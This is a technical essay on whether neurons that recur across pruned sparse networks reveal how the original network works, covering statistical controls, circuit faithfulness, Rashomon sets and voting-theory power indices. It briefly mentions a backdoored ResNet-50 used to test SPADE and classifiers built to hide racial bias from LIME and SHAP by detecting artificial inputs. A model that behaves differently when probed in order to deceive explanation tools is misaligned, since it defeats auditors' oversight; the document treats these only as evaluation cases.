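The bound also conflicts with the way the pruning study pooled masks of all sizes. If the median masks on its fronts had come from proper resampling, the bound at a threshold of 0.8 would range from about 4 for the eye diseases to about 82 for the artworks. It would be higher still if each run contributed its whole front, because $q$ would include every neuron that any mask on the front keeps. Using only tiny masks of, for example, 20 neurons would lower the bound on false alarms but may miss most of the neurons that matter. *Controlling false discoveries in high-dimensional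 situations* (2014) recommends making $q$ large enough for the method to pick all the useful variables.

### Making the count more trustworthy

The simplest remedy is to take one mask from each run, using a rule fixed in advance, such as the most accurate mask with at most 205 neurons. Runs with separate random founders are independent given the pictures, so the chance calculation applies. With ten runs, about 0.3 neurons should reach six appearances by chance, and fewer than one in a thousand such experiments would produce a neuron with eight. Ten runs are therefore enough to test whether a neuron recurs more often than expected by chance, though they may be too few for comparing accuracies.

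Ranking the neurons on five runs and checking the top ten on the other five is even better. By chance, about 17 of all 2,048 neurons would appear in at least three of five masks, but the expected number among ten neurons chosen beforehand is only 0.09. The highest frequencies are also partly due to luck and tend to fall when someone repeats the search, and this check corrects for that.

Keeping a separate count for each run also lets us compare masks within a run with masks from different runs. Masks from the same run may share more neurons, and the size of this gap measures how much ancestry and drift contribute. Results from Poyatos and colleagues in 2022 hint that the gap could be large. They found near-identical masks within runs, most of which differed in at most 4% of their entries, whereas two unrelated masks that each keep half the neurons would differ in about 50%.

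Giving each run fresh founders can't remove the effect of coincidences in the pictures. To do that, each run needs its own random half of the data, as in stability selection, or at least a different division into training and test pictures. There are only 480 training pictures for the eye diseases, so halving them would reduce accuracy somewhat, and the neurons that work best with 240 pictures may differ slightly from those that work best with 480.

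A control with shuffled labels shows how often neurons recur for reasons unrelated to the classes. The researcher assigns the class labels to the pictures at random and runs the entire search again. This preserves the neurons' outputs and their correlations but removes any real connection with the classes. Neurons that still recur must do so for other reasons, such as ancestry, the pressure for small masks, the detection of unfamiliar pictures or luck with the test set. If 200 unrelated masks classify 121 pictures at random into four equally common classes, the best will get about 36% right by luck, though each has an expected accuracy of 25%. The real count is convincing only if its top frequencies are clearly higher than those in the shuffled searches. Beating all of 19 shuffled collections of ten runs each would correspond to the usual 5% significance level, but on the eye-disease pictures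 this would take over 1,000 hours of computing. A handful of shuffled runs would still give a useful idea of the background level.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) recommends a related control for interpretability methods in general, which is to repeat the analysis on a network with the same architecture but random weights. For recurrence counts, that would mean replacing the trained ResNet-50 with a random one. Random filters still respond to colours and edges, so the heads might do better than guessing. If the neurons those heads used recurred just as strongly, high recurrence would be no evidence that the trained neurons had learned anything special.

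Finally, the researcher can count separately at several accuracy thresholds, for example among eye-disease solutions above 50%, 60% and 65%. This keeps very small, inaccurate networks from having as much influence as good ones. But more accurate masks tend to be larger, so even useless neurons will recur more often as the threshold rises. The researcher should therefore compare each frequency with the average share of neurons kept at that threshold. A frequency of 30% among masks that keep 3% of neurons is ten times the average, while 60% among masks that keep 15% is only four times. The researcher must also report how many runs still contribute, since a strict threshold may leave only five.

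## Whether a sparse solution shows how the original network works

A neuron can recur across sparse solutions far more often than expected by chance and still play no part in how the original network works. How much its recurrence reveals about that network depends on which solutions were counted. They could come from one trained network under different masks with its weights fixed, from many heads each retrained under its own mask, or from all the models that do the task about equally well.

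| Collection | What a high recurrence frequency suggests | What follows for the original network |
|---|---|---|
| One trained network, weights fixed | The neuron often belongs to small groups that are enough for the existing weights | The existing weights can produce the answer with its help, though they may not need it |
| Heads retrained under each mask | New heads can easily learn the classes from the neuron's output | Nothing directly |
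| All good models for the task | Most good models use the neuron | Nothing, unless every good model relies on it and the original is one of them |

The counts of Poyatos and colleagues belong in the middle row, because their search trains a new head for every mask.

Retraining can make a neuron look important even if the original head gives it zero weight. Suppose two neurons, D and E, have outputs $d$ and $e$ that are identical on every picture and equal 1 on a particular picture. The original head computes the logit of the correct class as $3d + 0e$, and a rival class has a fixed logit of 2.

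| Neurons kept | Correct class's logit, original weights | Correct class's logit, retrained head |
|---|---|---|
| D and E | 3 | 3 |
| D only | 3 | 3 |
| E only | 0 (wrong prediction) | 3 |
| neither | 0 (wrong prediction) | 0 (wrong prediction) |

A head retrained on E alone learns to give E a weight of 3. Across the minimal retrained solutions, D and E each have a recurrence frequency of one half. With the original weights, D alone is the only minimal solution, and ablating E makes no difference, whichever other neurons are also removed. This failure is worse than the earlier one with A and B, where removing both would have shown that the head used them.

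Soltani Moakhar, Iofinova and colleagues (2023), in *SPADE*, raise the same objection to explaining a network through a retrained sparse head, since the explanation no longer corresponds to the original's predictions. Their method prunes the network separately for each picture and tries to reproduce what the original layers computed. For each layer it looks for a sparse weight matrix $\tilde W$ that minimises

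$$\lVert \tilde W X - Y \rVert^2$$

where $X$ holds the layer's inputs for the picture and some randomly altered copies of it, and $Y$ holds the original outputs. The surviving weights can change, but only to imitate the original network and not to fit the labels.

The SPADE paper tested its method on a ResNet-50 with planted backdoors. A small patch, such as a heart emoji, made the network classify a fox as a goose, so the pixels that caused the mistake were known. Ten methods for highlighting those pixels had an average error of 8.99%, which fell to 3.45% when the network was first pruned with SPADE. An earlier method that retrains a very sparse final layer reduced the error by only 0.49%. The comparison favours imitating the original network over retraining, but SPADE also prunes every layer and adapts to each picture, so retraining may explain only part of the difference.

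### Circuits cut from a fixed network

A *circuit* is a part of a network that carries out a particular behaviour. In *Isolating sparse, category-computing circuits in deep neural networks*, Andrade and Konkle (2025) extracted a circuit for each of the 1,000 classes of AlexNet, an older image classifier, without retraining its weights. They estimated how much each connection contributes to a class's output by multiplying its activation by the gradient and averaging over a few pictures; four per class were enough for a stable ranking. They then removed the lowest-ranked connections until accuracy on 20 pictures per class fell below a threshold. They trained only one number per circuit, which shifts the class's output up or down.

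They tested each circuit on 30 new pictures per class, using its output in place of the full network's. The circuits averaged 47.5% accuracy, compared with 52.3% for the unpruned network, so they preserved 90.9% of its accuracy. Their average sparsity was 45.3%, so more than half the connections remained. The median eye-disease mask in the study by Poyatos and colleagues kept about 3% of the neurons. The figures aren't directly comparable, because AlexNet has far more classes and its circuits run through the whole network, but being able to train a new head probably explains some of the gap.

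These circuits support a stronger claim than a count over retrained heads does. The original connections in a circuit are nearly enough to recognise the class, with only the one adjustment. Separate circuits also let researchers compare classes, which a pooled recurrence count does not. Most pairs of classes had very similar circuits, though some were clearly distinct. But Andrade and Konkle don't report deleting a circuit from the full network, so the connections they pruned might also be able to recognise the class.

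### Neurons that fire only after pruning

Keeping the weights fixed doesn't guarantee that a pruned network works like the original. Khakzar, Baselizadeh and colleagues (2021), in *Neural Response Interpretation through the Lens of Critical Pathways*, examined methods that look for the few neurons behind the response to one picture. These methods choose a mask $m$ that solves

$$\min_m\; L\big(\Phi(x),\ \Phi(x;\, m \odot a)\big) \quad \text{with at most } \kappa \text{ neurons kept}$$

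where $\Phi(x)$ is the network's response to picture $x$, $a$ contains the outputs of its neurons, $m \odot a$ is what remains of them after masking, and $L$ measures the difference between the two responses. Only the final response has to match, so what happens on the way there can change completely.

For example, suppose a neuron deep in the network receives $2p - 3q$, where $p$ and $q$ are the outputs of two earlier neurons and both equal 1. Its input is −1, which the ReLU turns into zero. If the mask removes the neuron that outputs $q$, the input rises to 2 and the deeper neuron fires. Later layers now receive a signal that didn't exist in the original network, and the search may use it to restore the response.

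Khakzar and colleagues wrote a deliberately bad pruning algorithm to show how much a sparse solution can differ from the original network. It estimates the effect of removing each neuron as $|a_j\, \partial\Phi/\partial a_j|$, removes the neurons with the smallest effect, and repeats. Silent neurons score zero and would normally be removed first, but the algorithm keeps them. The team used it on 1,000 ImageNet photographs to cut VGG-16, another image classifier, down to 10% of its neurons. About 69% of the remaining neurons had been silent in the original network.

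The algorithm was deliberately designed to find such solutions, so this result shows only that they exist. The results for an existing method, Distillation Guided Routing, are more worrying. This method gives every neuron an adjustable gate and penalises open gates. When all gates started at 1, about 8% of the selected neurons had been inactive in the original network. When the gates started at random values, the selected neurons overlapped less with those that had been active in the original.

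Their alternative is to rank neurons by their contribution to the original response:

$$c_j = a_j \int_0^1 \frac{\partial \Phi(\alpha a_j;\, x)}{\partial a_j}\, d\alpha$$

The integral averages the gradient as the neuron's output rises from zero to its actual value, and the team approximated it in 50 steps. If $a_j$ is zero, the contribution is zero, so the lack of silent neurons in these paths follows from the formula and isn't evidence for the method. The team also generated pictures to maximise the response of a network restricted to one path, and these are better evidence. For a photograph of figs, the contribution-based paths produced recognisable figs even with 98% of the neurons removed, while most of the pruned paths produced something like noise.

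The recurrence counts of Poyatos and colleagues largely avoid this problem. Their masks cover a single layer at the end of a frozen ResNet-50, where removing one neuron can't change the output of another in the same layer. Pruning could activate silent neurons only in the head's hidden layer, which is retrained anyway.

### The dispute over weight-sparse transformers

A recent dispute about language models is about whether a mask finds a mechanism or creates one. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers, the kind of network used in most language models. They trained them on Python code while forcing most of the weights to be zero. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero. They then looked for the circuits that perform 20 simple tasks, such as deciding whether a string should end with a single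 or double quotation mark.

The search learns a mask over *nodes* (neurons and similar units) by minimising a combination of prediction error and circuit size. It does not change the weights, and it sets each removed node to its average output. Circuits in the sparse models were about one-sixteenth the size of those in ordinary models that predict code equally well. The quotation-mark circuit has 12 nodes and 9 connections. One neuron detects the opening mark, another registers its type, and an attention head carries that information to the end of the string.

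Gao and colleagues call their circuits both sufficient and necessary. The circuits still do the task when all other nodes are frozen, and freezing only the circuit's nodes severely damages the model's performance. The second result rules out a complete backup in the rest of the network, but not the possibility that some nodes in the circuit are unnecessary. The team found that their search does keep some nodes that have a negligible effect.

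They also used one circuit to predict mistakes. The circuit for closing nested lists averages a bracket signal over the preceding text, so a long list should dilute the signal and cause the model to close too few brackets. The unpruned model made this mistake, which is good evidence that the circuit captured something the model does.

The objection draws on a result about untrained networks. *What's Hidden in a Randomly Weighted Neural Network?* (2019) showed that image networks with random weights contain subnetworks that perform well, although no weight is ever adjusted. Shen, Yao and colleagues found the same in translation in *What's Hidden in a One-layer Randomly Weighted Transformer?* (2021). With a pretrained layer to represent the words, their masked random networks scored 34.14 and 25.24 on two benchmarks, which is 98% and 92% of what trained transformers achieved. A random network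 has no learned mechanism to discover. Its performance comes from the choice of mask, since choosing which of several thousand units to keep involves several thousand yes-or-no decisions.

*Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*, a post from the Anthropic Fellows Program, tests whether this also happens in weight-sparse models. Using two-layer models trained on simple stories, it confirms that sparse models usually have smaller circuits. But pruning also found a circuit for a nonsensical task, answering "is" after a male name and "when" after a female one. That circuit had about 30 nodes and over 95% accuracy, while the circuit for the real task, choosing between "he" and "she", had about 10 nodes. Some nodes also changed roles, including one that distinguished questions from statements in the pruned model but not in the original.

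In another experiment, especially relevant to recurrence, the model had to complete sentences like "when Leo went to the shop, Mia urged" with "him" or "her". The prompts used for pruning always paired a male and a female name, so the model could get the answer either by matching the gender of the first name or by choosing the opposite of the second. The original model was right 89% of the time on these prompts and 81% of the time when both names had the same gender, so it must usually have matched the first name. Of 100 pruning runs with different random starting points, 77 reached the required accuracy, but many of the resulting networks used only the second name and so failed almost completely when both names had the same gender.

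Neurons that recur across those 77 solutions could therefore belong to a rule that the original model hardly uses. Separate runs help to rule out luck and shared ancestry, but they can't correct a bias that affects every run. (The runs did share settings tuned for this model, so they may be less independent than they look.)

The post also ranks each model's nodes by how much ablating each one alone increases the error, and checks how many of the top 20 are in the circuit. All the circuits examined missed many of these nodes. This isn't decisive, because many of the missing nodes had outputs with no obvious meaning and may just keep the rest of the network in its normal range.

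There are good replies to parts of this criticism. The post set removed nodes to zero because that gave smaller circuits, whereas Gao and colleagues set them to their average values. The post concedes that averages might have produced more faithful circuits of around 100 nodes. In the discussion below the post, one commenter reports generally finding the opposite, that averages give smaller circuits. Another explains that anyone who can ablate many nodes at once can get almost any result by choosing nodes whose effects cancel out. The suggested remedy is to let an adversary decide which discarded nodes to ablate and which to leave on, so that a circuit passes only if it works in the worst case.

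The original team had also acknowledged that their circuits fall short of stricter tests. Passing was much harder when they replaced supposedly irrelevant nodes with values from other inputs rather than with averages. The post criticizes only the pruning algorithm, not training with sparse weights.

Sparse training does seem to make the parts of a network easier to understand, even if pruning sometimes misrepresents how they work together. Later work supports this distinction. In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) ablated single weights in complete models instead of searching for circuits. A language model wrote a short rule for when each weight matters. The researchers then removed the weight everywhere except where the rule applied, and accepted the rule if this recovered at least 75% of the lost performance and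 the opposite rule recovered at most 25%. On new text, rules held up reliably for 15.0% and 9.6% of the nonzero weights in two sparse models, but for only 1.5% and 0.4% in two ordinary ones.

### Several circuits for one behaviour

One network can contain many valid circuits, which is a problem even for a perfect search. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) used networks small enough to check every possibility. One had two hidden layers of three neurons and computed XOR, which is true if exactly one of its two inputs is true. They found 85 circuits that reproduced its behaviour perfectly with the original weights. On average, each circuit had 536 consistent interpretations in terms of logic gates.

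Widening the hidden layers from two neurons to five raised the median number of interpretations per network from 38 to 910,000. None of the networks had exactly one interpretation. Networks that learned several tasks at once had fewer, perhaps because they had less spare capacity. In a larger network trained to tell handwritten zeros from ones, the team found 3,209 valid circuits in the last few layers alone.

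These totals probably exaggerate the disagreement, because adding a harmless connection to a valid circuit produces another valid circuit. Counting only minimal circuits would lower the totals. Still, Méloux and colleagues found that they couldn't single out one explanation by its simplicity, and they doubt that a circuit should be dismissed for having one more node than another.

They also ask whether an explanation needs to be unique. If its purpose is to predict or control the network, several explanations may serve equally well. That seems right for predicting mistakes on long lists. It is less satisfactory for identifying which neurons were responsible for a decision, since two valid circuits may contain different neurons. Counting how often a neuron appears across all valid circuits is a reasonable response because it avoids choosing one circuit arbitrarily.

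### All the good models

Statisticians have applied the same idea to whole models. A *Rashomon set* contains every model of a certain type that is nearly as good as the best one:

$$R_\varepsilon = \{\, f \in F : \ell(f) \le \min_{f' \in F} \ell(f') + \varepsilon \,\}$$

Here $F$ is the type of model, such as all linear heads on 2,048 neurons, $\ell$ is the prediction error, and $\varepsilon$ is how much extra error is acceptable. *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (2024) warns that researchers who each study a single model may reach different conclusions from the same data.

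Fisher, Rudin and Dominici proposed reporting a range instead. They measure a model's reliance on a variable by shuffling the variable's values among the examples and recording how much worse the predictions become. *Model class reliance* is the range from the lowest to the highest reliance in the Rashomon set. Every good model relies on the variable if the lowest value is well above zero, but some good model may not if the range includes zero.

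In the example with D and E, all heads whose two weights add up to 3 give identical logits. If negative weights aren't allowed, these heads' reliance on E ranges from none to complete, and the original head doesn't rely on E at all.

The range of a variable's importance across good models can be unstable. Donnelly, Rudin and colleagues (2023) demonstrated this in *The Rashomon Importance Distribution* by sampling with replacement from an artificial dataset of 124 observations to create 500 datasets. The number of good models varied from ten to more than ten thousand across these datasets. One variable's importance ranged from −0.1 to 0.33 in one sample, which suggests that some good models ignore it, and from 0.33 to 0.36 in another, which suggests that they all need it.

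Their solution averages over both models and datasets. For each of $B$ resampled datasets they find the Rashomon set $R_b$, measure the importance $\phi_j$ of variable $j$ in every model, and compute

$$\widehat{RID}_j(k) = \frac{1}{B}\sum_{b=1}^{B} \frac{\text{number of models in } R_b \text{ with } \phi_j \le k}{\text{number of models in } R_b}$$

This is the average share of good models in which the variable's importance is at most $k$. Recurrence frequency is a special case. If $\phi_j$ is 1 when a model keeps neuron $j$ and 0 when it doesn't, then $1 - \widehat{RID}_j(0)$ is the neuron's recurrence frequency among good models, averaged over the resampled datasets. The general version is more informative because a head can keep a neuron but give it a weight close to zero.

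A Pareto front is a poor substitute for a Rashomon set. The sparsest eye-disease solution is 19 percentage points less accurate than the median-sized one, so no Rashomon set with a sensible $\varepsilon$ would include both. The front also omits most good models, because it keeps only those that the search found and that no other solution dominated. Listing every good model is rarely possible. When Donnelly and colleagues wrote their paper, decision trees were the only nonlinear models for which software could compute the entire Rashomon set.

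The Rashomon set shows that the original network relies on a neuron only if every good model of the same type relies on it and the original is one of those models. The two citrus-leaf neurons that appear in every solution on their front are candidates, but the search did not test whether a good head could be found without them. A researcher could remove both neurons and train new heads on the other 2,046. One head that matched the original accuracy would show that good models don't need the pair, while repeated failures would make it more likely that the original network depends on at least one of them.

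## The exact relation between recurrence and ablation

For one picture and one network with fixed weights, recurrence and ablation both depend on which sets of neurons are sufficient to preserve the prediction. A neuron appears in every sufficient set if and only if removing it alone destroys the prediction, and this is the one case where the two measures agree exactly. For neurons that appear less often, the recurrence ranking depends on which sufficient sets the researcher counts, and counting only the minimal ones can reverse the order that ablation gives.

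The proof assumes *monotonicity*, which means that adding neurons to a sufficient set never makes it insufficient. Trained networks can violate this assumption, and the equivalence then holds in only one direction.

### Six neurons

Suppose a head adds up the outputs of six neurons, N, A, B, C, D and E (unrelated to the neurons with these letters in earlier examples). On one picture, they contribute 7, 4, 3, 1, 1 and 1 to the logit of the correct class, for a total of 17. A rival class has a fixed logit of 10.5.

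Without N, the other five contribute only 10, so every sufficient set includes N. The rest of the set must then contribute at least 4. A can do that alone, while B needs at least one of C, D and E. The minimal sufficient sets are therefore NA, NBC, NBD and NBE. Across these four, N has a recurrence frequency of 100%, B has 75%, and A, C, D and E have 25% each.

Ablating N alone lowers the logit to 10, and the network misclassifies the picture. Ablating any other neuron leaves a logit of at least 13, so the prediction stays correct. N is the only necessary neuron and the only one with a frequency of 100%.

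### Why 100% recurrence means necessity

*Feature Necessity & Relevancy in ML Classifier Explanations* (Huang, Cooper and colleagues, 2022) proves the equivalence for a classifier's input features. The same argument works for neurons if adding neurons never worsens performance. Here $t$ denotes the neuron in question.

1. Suppose $t$ is in every sufficient set. The set of all neurons except $t$ doesn't contain $t$, so it isn't sufficient. Removing $t$ from the intact network therefore destroys the prediction.
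2. Suppose instead that some sufficient set lacks $t$. Add every other neuron to it except $t$. Adding neurons never hurts, so the enlarged set is still sufficient. But this set is the intact network without $t$, so removing $t$ leaves the prediction as it was.

Counting only the minimal sufficient sets, instead of all sufficient sets, does not change which neurons appear in every set. Removing neurons from a sufficient set for as long as it stays sufficient leaves a minimal set. Every sufficient set therefore contains a minimal one, so a neuron that is in all the minimal sets is in every sufficient set.

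A single ablation can therefore show whether a neuron appears in every sufficient set. A search takes much more computation and is less reliable, because it finds only some of the sets.

Monotonicity is more plausible if every mask gets a retrained head, as in the search by Poyatos and colleagues, because a new head can give an unhelpful neuron a weight of zero (though it may not learn to with few training images). But "removing $t$" then means removing it and training a new head, so the theorem no longer establishes whether $t$ is necessary with the original head.

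### Where the rankings part

Single ablation gives A, B, C, D and E the same score because it tests each neuron with all the others in place. The *Banzhaf index* instead tests each neuron with every combination of the others. The other five neurons can be kept or removed in 32 ways, and a neuron's index is the share of these combinations in which removing it destroys the prediction.

- N matters in 23 of the 32 combinations, which are all those where the other neurons contribute at least 4.
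- A matters only if N is present, which leaves 16 combinations. In seven of them, B and at least one of C, D and E would save the prediction anyway. That leaves nine.
- B matters if N is present, A is absent, and at least one of C, D and E is there to help. That makes seven.
- C matters only when N and B are present and A, D and E are all absent, which is one combination. The same goes for D and E.

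| Neuron | Does removing it alone change the prediction? | Share of the 4 minimal sets | Banzhaf index |
|---|---|---|---|
| N | yes | 100% | 23/32 |
| A | no | 25% | 9/32 |
| B | no | 75% | 7/32 |
| C, D, E | no | 25% each | 1/32 each |

Recurrence over the minimal sets ranks B far above A, while averaged ablation ranks A slightly above B. The recurrence ranking is hard to defend. Whenever adding B would make a set sufficient, adding A instead would too, and adding A to N alone makes a sufficient set, while adding B does not. In voting theory, where many of these ideas come from, A is "more desirable" than B under the definition in *Complexity of comparison of influence of players in simple games* (Aziz, 2008).

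B scores so highly because it must be paired with one of three other neurons, and each pairing adds a minimal set containing B. If ten neurons could fill that role, B would be in 10 of 11 minimal sets and A in only one, although A could still replace B everywhere. The Banzhaf index would hardly separate them, since A would be decisive in 1,025 combinations and B in 1,023. This could easily happen in a layer with many near-copies of the same neuron, where the copies would look unimportant while any neuron that had to be paired with one of them would look vital.

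### Counting every sufficient set

The disagreement between A and B comes from counting only minimal sets. If the researcher counts every sufficient set, recurrence and the Banzhaf index always rank the neurons in the same order.

Let $W$ be the number of sufficient sets, $n_j$ the number that contain neuron $j$, and $k_j$ the number of combinations of the other neurons in which $j$ matters. Take each of the $W - n_j$ sufficient sets without $j$ and add $j$ to it. By monotonicity the result is another sufficient set, so this pairs each set without $j$ with one that has it. The sufficient sets with $j$ that have no partner are the ones that fail when $j$ is removed, and there are $k_j$ of them. So $n_j = (W - n_j) + k_j$, which gives

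$$n_j = \frac{W + k_j}{2}$$

The example has 23 sufficient sets. N is in $(23+23)/2 = 23$ of them, A in 16, B in 15, and C, D and E in 12 each. (Aziz calls these counts the Chow parameters.) Dividing by $W$ turns them into recurrence frequencies:

$$r_j = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{k_j}{2W}$$

$W$ is the same for every neuron, so ranking by $r_j$ gives the same order as ranking by $k_j$. A neuron that never matters has a frequency of 50%, not zero, because adding or removing it never changes whether a set is sufficient. A's frequency is only 70%, and B's is 65%.

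It would be wrong to conclude that the counts from a sparse search approximate averaged ablation. Of all possible masks over 2,048 neurons, more than 99% keep between 960 and 1,088, whereas the median eye-disease mask of Poyatos and colleagues keeps about 68. A search for sparse solutions looks at a tiny and very unusual corner of the full list. Even in the small example, the size of the sets makes a difference:

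| Neurons in the set | Sufficient sets | With A | With B | With C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 7 | 4 | 4 | 2 |
| 4 | 9 | 6 | 6 | 5 |
| 5 | 5 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 6 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

A and B are equally frequent at every size except the smallest. On this picture, a Pareto front for size and correctness would contain only NA and the empty mask, so A would recur in every useful solution and B in none. Another common method starts with all six neurons, goes through them once in random order, and removes each one unless doing so changes the prediction. It ends at NA in 55% of orders and at a set containing B in the other 45%. With the same six neurons and the same weights, A's frequency can therefore be 25%, 55%, 70% or 100%.

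Counting minimal sets by size can correct the ranking. Aziz proves that two players can be compared by counting the minimal sets that contain each one, starting with the smallest size. The more desirable player is the one in more sets at the first size where the counts differ. A ranks above B because A is in one minimal set of two neurons and B is in none. The rule requires that, of any two neurons, one can always replace the other. This holds in a head where each neuron adds a fixed, non-negative amount and the total has to reach a threshold. But in such a head, the effects of single ablations on the logit are 7, 4, 3, 1, 1 and 1, which give the order directly.

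### Indices from voting theory

Economists and political scientists developed these measures to work out how much power each party has in a parliament. A sufficient set corresponds to a coalition with enough votes to pass a law, and a necessary neuron corresponds to a party with a veto. Single ablation is also one of these measures. *Dimensions of Power* (Naudot, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) calls it the counterfactual value, which compares the full set of players with the same set without one player.

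The *Holler-Packel index* of a player is the number, or the share, of minimal winning coalitions it belongs to. It is therefore the recurrence frequency over minimal sufficient sets. The *Deegan-Packel index* gives each minimal set one point, divides the point equally among its members, and averages over the sets, so membership of a small set counts for more. The Banzhaf index and the *Shapley value* use all combinations. If $v(S)$ is 1 for a sufficient set and 0 otherwise, and there are $n$ neurons, they are

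$$\text{Banzhaf}_j = \sum_{S} \frac{1}{2^{n-1}}\,\big[v(S\cup\{j\}) - v(S)\big]$$

$$\text{Shapley}_j = \sum_{S} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[v(S\cup\{j\}) - v(S)\big]$$

where $S$ runs over the combinations of the other neurons. The only difference is the weights. Banzhaf treats all combinations alike, while Shapley gives each size of combination the same total weight. If the neurons join one at a time in random order, the Shapley value is the probability that neuron $j$ is the one that makes the set sufficient.

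| Index | N | A | B | C, D, E |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Holler-Packel (share of minimal sets) | 1.000 | 0.250 | 0.750 | 0.250 |
| Deegan-Packel | 0.375 | 0.125 | 0.250 | 0.083 |
| Banzhaf | 0.719 | 0.281 | 0.219 | 0.031 |
| Shapley | 0.633 | 0.183 | 0.133 | 0.017 |

The Deegan-Packel index ranks A above C, D and E because A's minimal set is smaller, but it still ranks B first. The two indices that also count non-minimal sets rank A first.

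Researchers often justify an index by its *axioms*, a short list of requirements that no other index meets. Biradar, Izza and colleagues (2023), in *Axiomatic Aggregations of Abductive Explanations*, do this for both of the indices based on minimal sets. Three of the requirements are the same for each:

- A score can't fall if a player gains minimal sets and loses none.
- Renaming the players doesn't change their scores.
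- A player in no minimal set scores zero.

The fourth requirement sets the total of the scores. If the total must equal the combined size of the minimal sets (11 in the example), the only possible index is the Holler-Packel count. If it must equal the number of minimal sets (four), the only possible index is Deegan-Packel before averaging.

This is a rather weak argument for either index, since few people have a firm view on what the scores should add up to. Biradar, Viswanathan and Zick (2021) concede in an earlier paper, *Model Explanations via the Axiomatic Causal Lens*, that the Holler-Packel total is "not intuitively obvious". The axioms also don't require A to score at least as high as B, and Aziz notes that both indices can violate requirements of that kind.

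The Shapley value has a more demanding first axiom. If a player adds at least as much to every combination in one game as in another, its score must be at least as high in the first game. Only the Shapley value satisfies this axiom while also treating interchangeable players equally, giving zero to players that never matter, and making the scores add up to the value of the full set. The Banzhaf index meets the same requirements, except that its scores add up to a different total.

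*From SHAP Scores to Feature Importance Scores* (Létoffé, Huang and colleagues, 2024) gives a starker example of how Holler-Packel can go wrong. The minimal sets are {1}, {2, 3, 4, 5, 6} and {2, 3, 4, 5, 7}. Feature 1 is enough by itself, but Holler-Packel ranks it below features 2 to 5 because it is in one minimal set and they are each in two. The Banzhaf index is 61/64 for feature 1 and 3/64 for feature 2.

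Real data show the same tendency. Biradar and colleagues (2021) trained a small decision tree to predict from census data whether a person earns more than $50,000, and compared six indices on 1,000 people. Cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists of scores are proportional, averaged 0.99 between Banzhaf and Shapley but only 0.87 between Banzhaf and Holler-Packel. The features that Holler-Packel ranked highest were less often necessary or sufficient for the prediction. The team attributes this to features that belong to many sets but no small ones.

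That study used minimal sets of features that can change the prediction, which are the counterpart of minimal sufficient sets. For the six neurons, the smallest groups whose removal destroys the prediction are: N alone; A and B; and A, C, D and E. A is in two of the three groups and N is in only one, so counting appearances ranks A above N, the only necessary neuron. A researcher who ablates groups of neurons and counts how often each neuron appears in a damaging group could therefore also be misled. The Banzhaf index doesn't have this problem. It is the same whether one adds neurons or removes them, because each neuron matters in the same combinations either way.

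### The same count for input features

Explanations of single predictions already use recurrence over minimal sufficient sets, with input features in place of neurons. *On Formal Feature Attribution and Its Approximation* (Yu, Ignatiev and Stuckey, 2023) defines the *formal feature attribution* of a feature as the share of minimal explanations that contain it, where an explanation is a set of features whose values guarantee the prediction. Biradar and colleagues point out that this is the Holler-Packel index, and that a version weighted by explanation size is the Deegan-Packel index.

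In one example from Yu and colleagues, a model predicts that a man earns less than $50,000. The prediction has two minimal explanations, his education and working hours, or his education and marital status. Education appears in both, so it scores 100%, and the other two features score 50% each. LIME and SHAP, popular methods that estimate importance by altering the inputs, also assigned some importance to a fourth feature, relationship, which was irrelevant to the prediction.

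Counting minimal explanations can also expose a model that hides its bias. Biradar and colleagues (2023) tested classifiers that another team had designed to fool LIME or SHAP. These classifiers used race to classify real defendants in Florida but switched to harmless features when an input looked artificial. On the classifier designed to fool LIME, LIME never placed race among the top three features, while Holler-Packel ranked it first for 84.5% of defendants. On the one designed to fool SHAP, SHAP ranked race first for 41.6% of defendants and Holler-Packel did so for 86.7%. So the count can be useful in practice, at least when one feature dominates the decision.

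These indices apply to neurons only by analogy. In this literature, a set of features is sufficient if fixing their values keeps the prediction the same *whatever values the other features take*. A neuron mask tests only the case where all the removed neurons are set to zero. The stricter definition guarantees monotonicity, because fixing one more feature can only rule out possibilities, but neuron masks have no such guarantee. Naudot and colleagues also note that the games used to explain AI systems need not be monotone.

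### When extra neurons hurt

In an ordinary linear head, a neuron can easily reduce the correct class's lead over its rival. Suppose neurons P and Q each add 2 to this lead, and a third neuron, H, subtracts 3. The intact network has a lead of 1. Removing either P or Q changes the lead to −1, so both are necessary. Yet either one alone gives a lead of 2, so the two minimal sufficient sets are {P} and {Q}, and each necessary neuron has a recurrence frequency of only 50%.

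The proof fails at step 2, which would start with the sufficient set {Q}, add every neuron except P, and conclude that the result is sufficient. The added neurons include H, and the lead drops to −1. Step 1 doesn't depend on monotonicity, so a neuron that is in every sufficient set is still necessary. But in such a network, a low frequency doesn't rule out necessity.

The counting identity still holds with a small change. Let $k_j$ be the number of combinations in which adding neuron $j$ corrects the prediction, minus the number in which adding it makes the prediction wrong. The four sufficient sets here are P, Q, PQ and PQH. H corrects no predictions and ruins two sets, so the identity gives $(4-2)/2 = 1$ sufficient set containing H, which is PQH. When a researcher counts all sufficient sets, a neuron that appears in fewer than half of them ruins the prediction more often than it corrects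 it.

Rescues and harm can also cancel out completely. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (Hadad, Katz and Bassan, 2026) describes a toy circuit with two binary inputs, $x_1$ and $x_2$, and six components. One component carries $x_2$, two carry $x_1$, two are 1 only when the inputs differ, and the last is always 0. The output is 1 if an odd number of components are 1. The duplicates cancel, so the output always equals $x_2$. Removing any one of the first five components makes the output wrong for some inputs, while removing the sixth has no effect. Yet 16 sets of components reproduce the output for every input, and each component, including the sixth, is in exactly eight of them.

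The same circuit shows that "minimal" has more than one meaning without monotonicity. Take the component that carries $x_2$ together with the two that carry $x_1$. Removing any one of the three breaks the set, but removing both copies of $x_1$ leaves a set that works. Hadad and colleagues call a set *locally minimal* if removing any single component breaks it, *subset-minimal* if no smaller set inside it works, and *cardinally minimal* if no smaller set in the circuit works. The circuit has eight locally minimal sets, five subset-minimal ones and one that is cardinally minimal. The component that carries $x_2$ is in 50% of the locally minimal sets, 20% of the subset-minimal ones and 100% of the cardinally minimal ones, so anyone reporting a recurrence count should state which kind they used.

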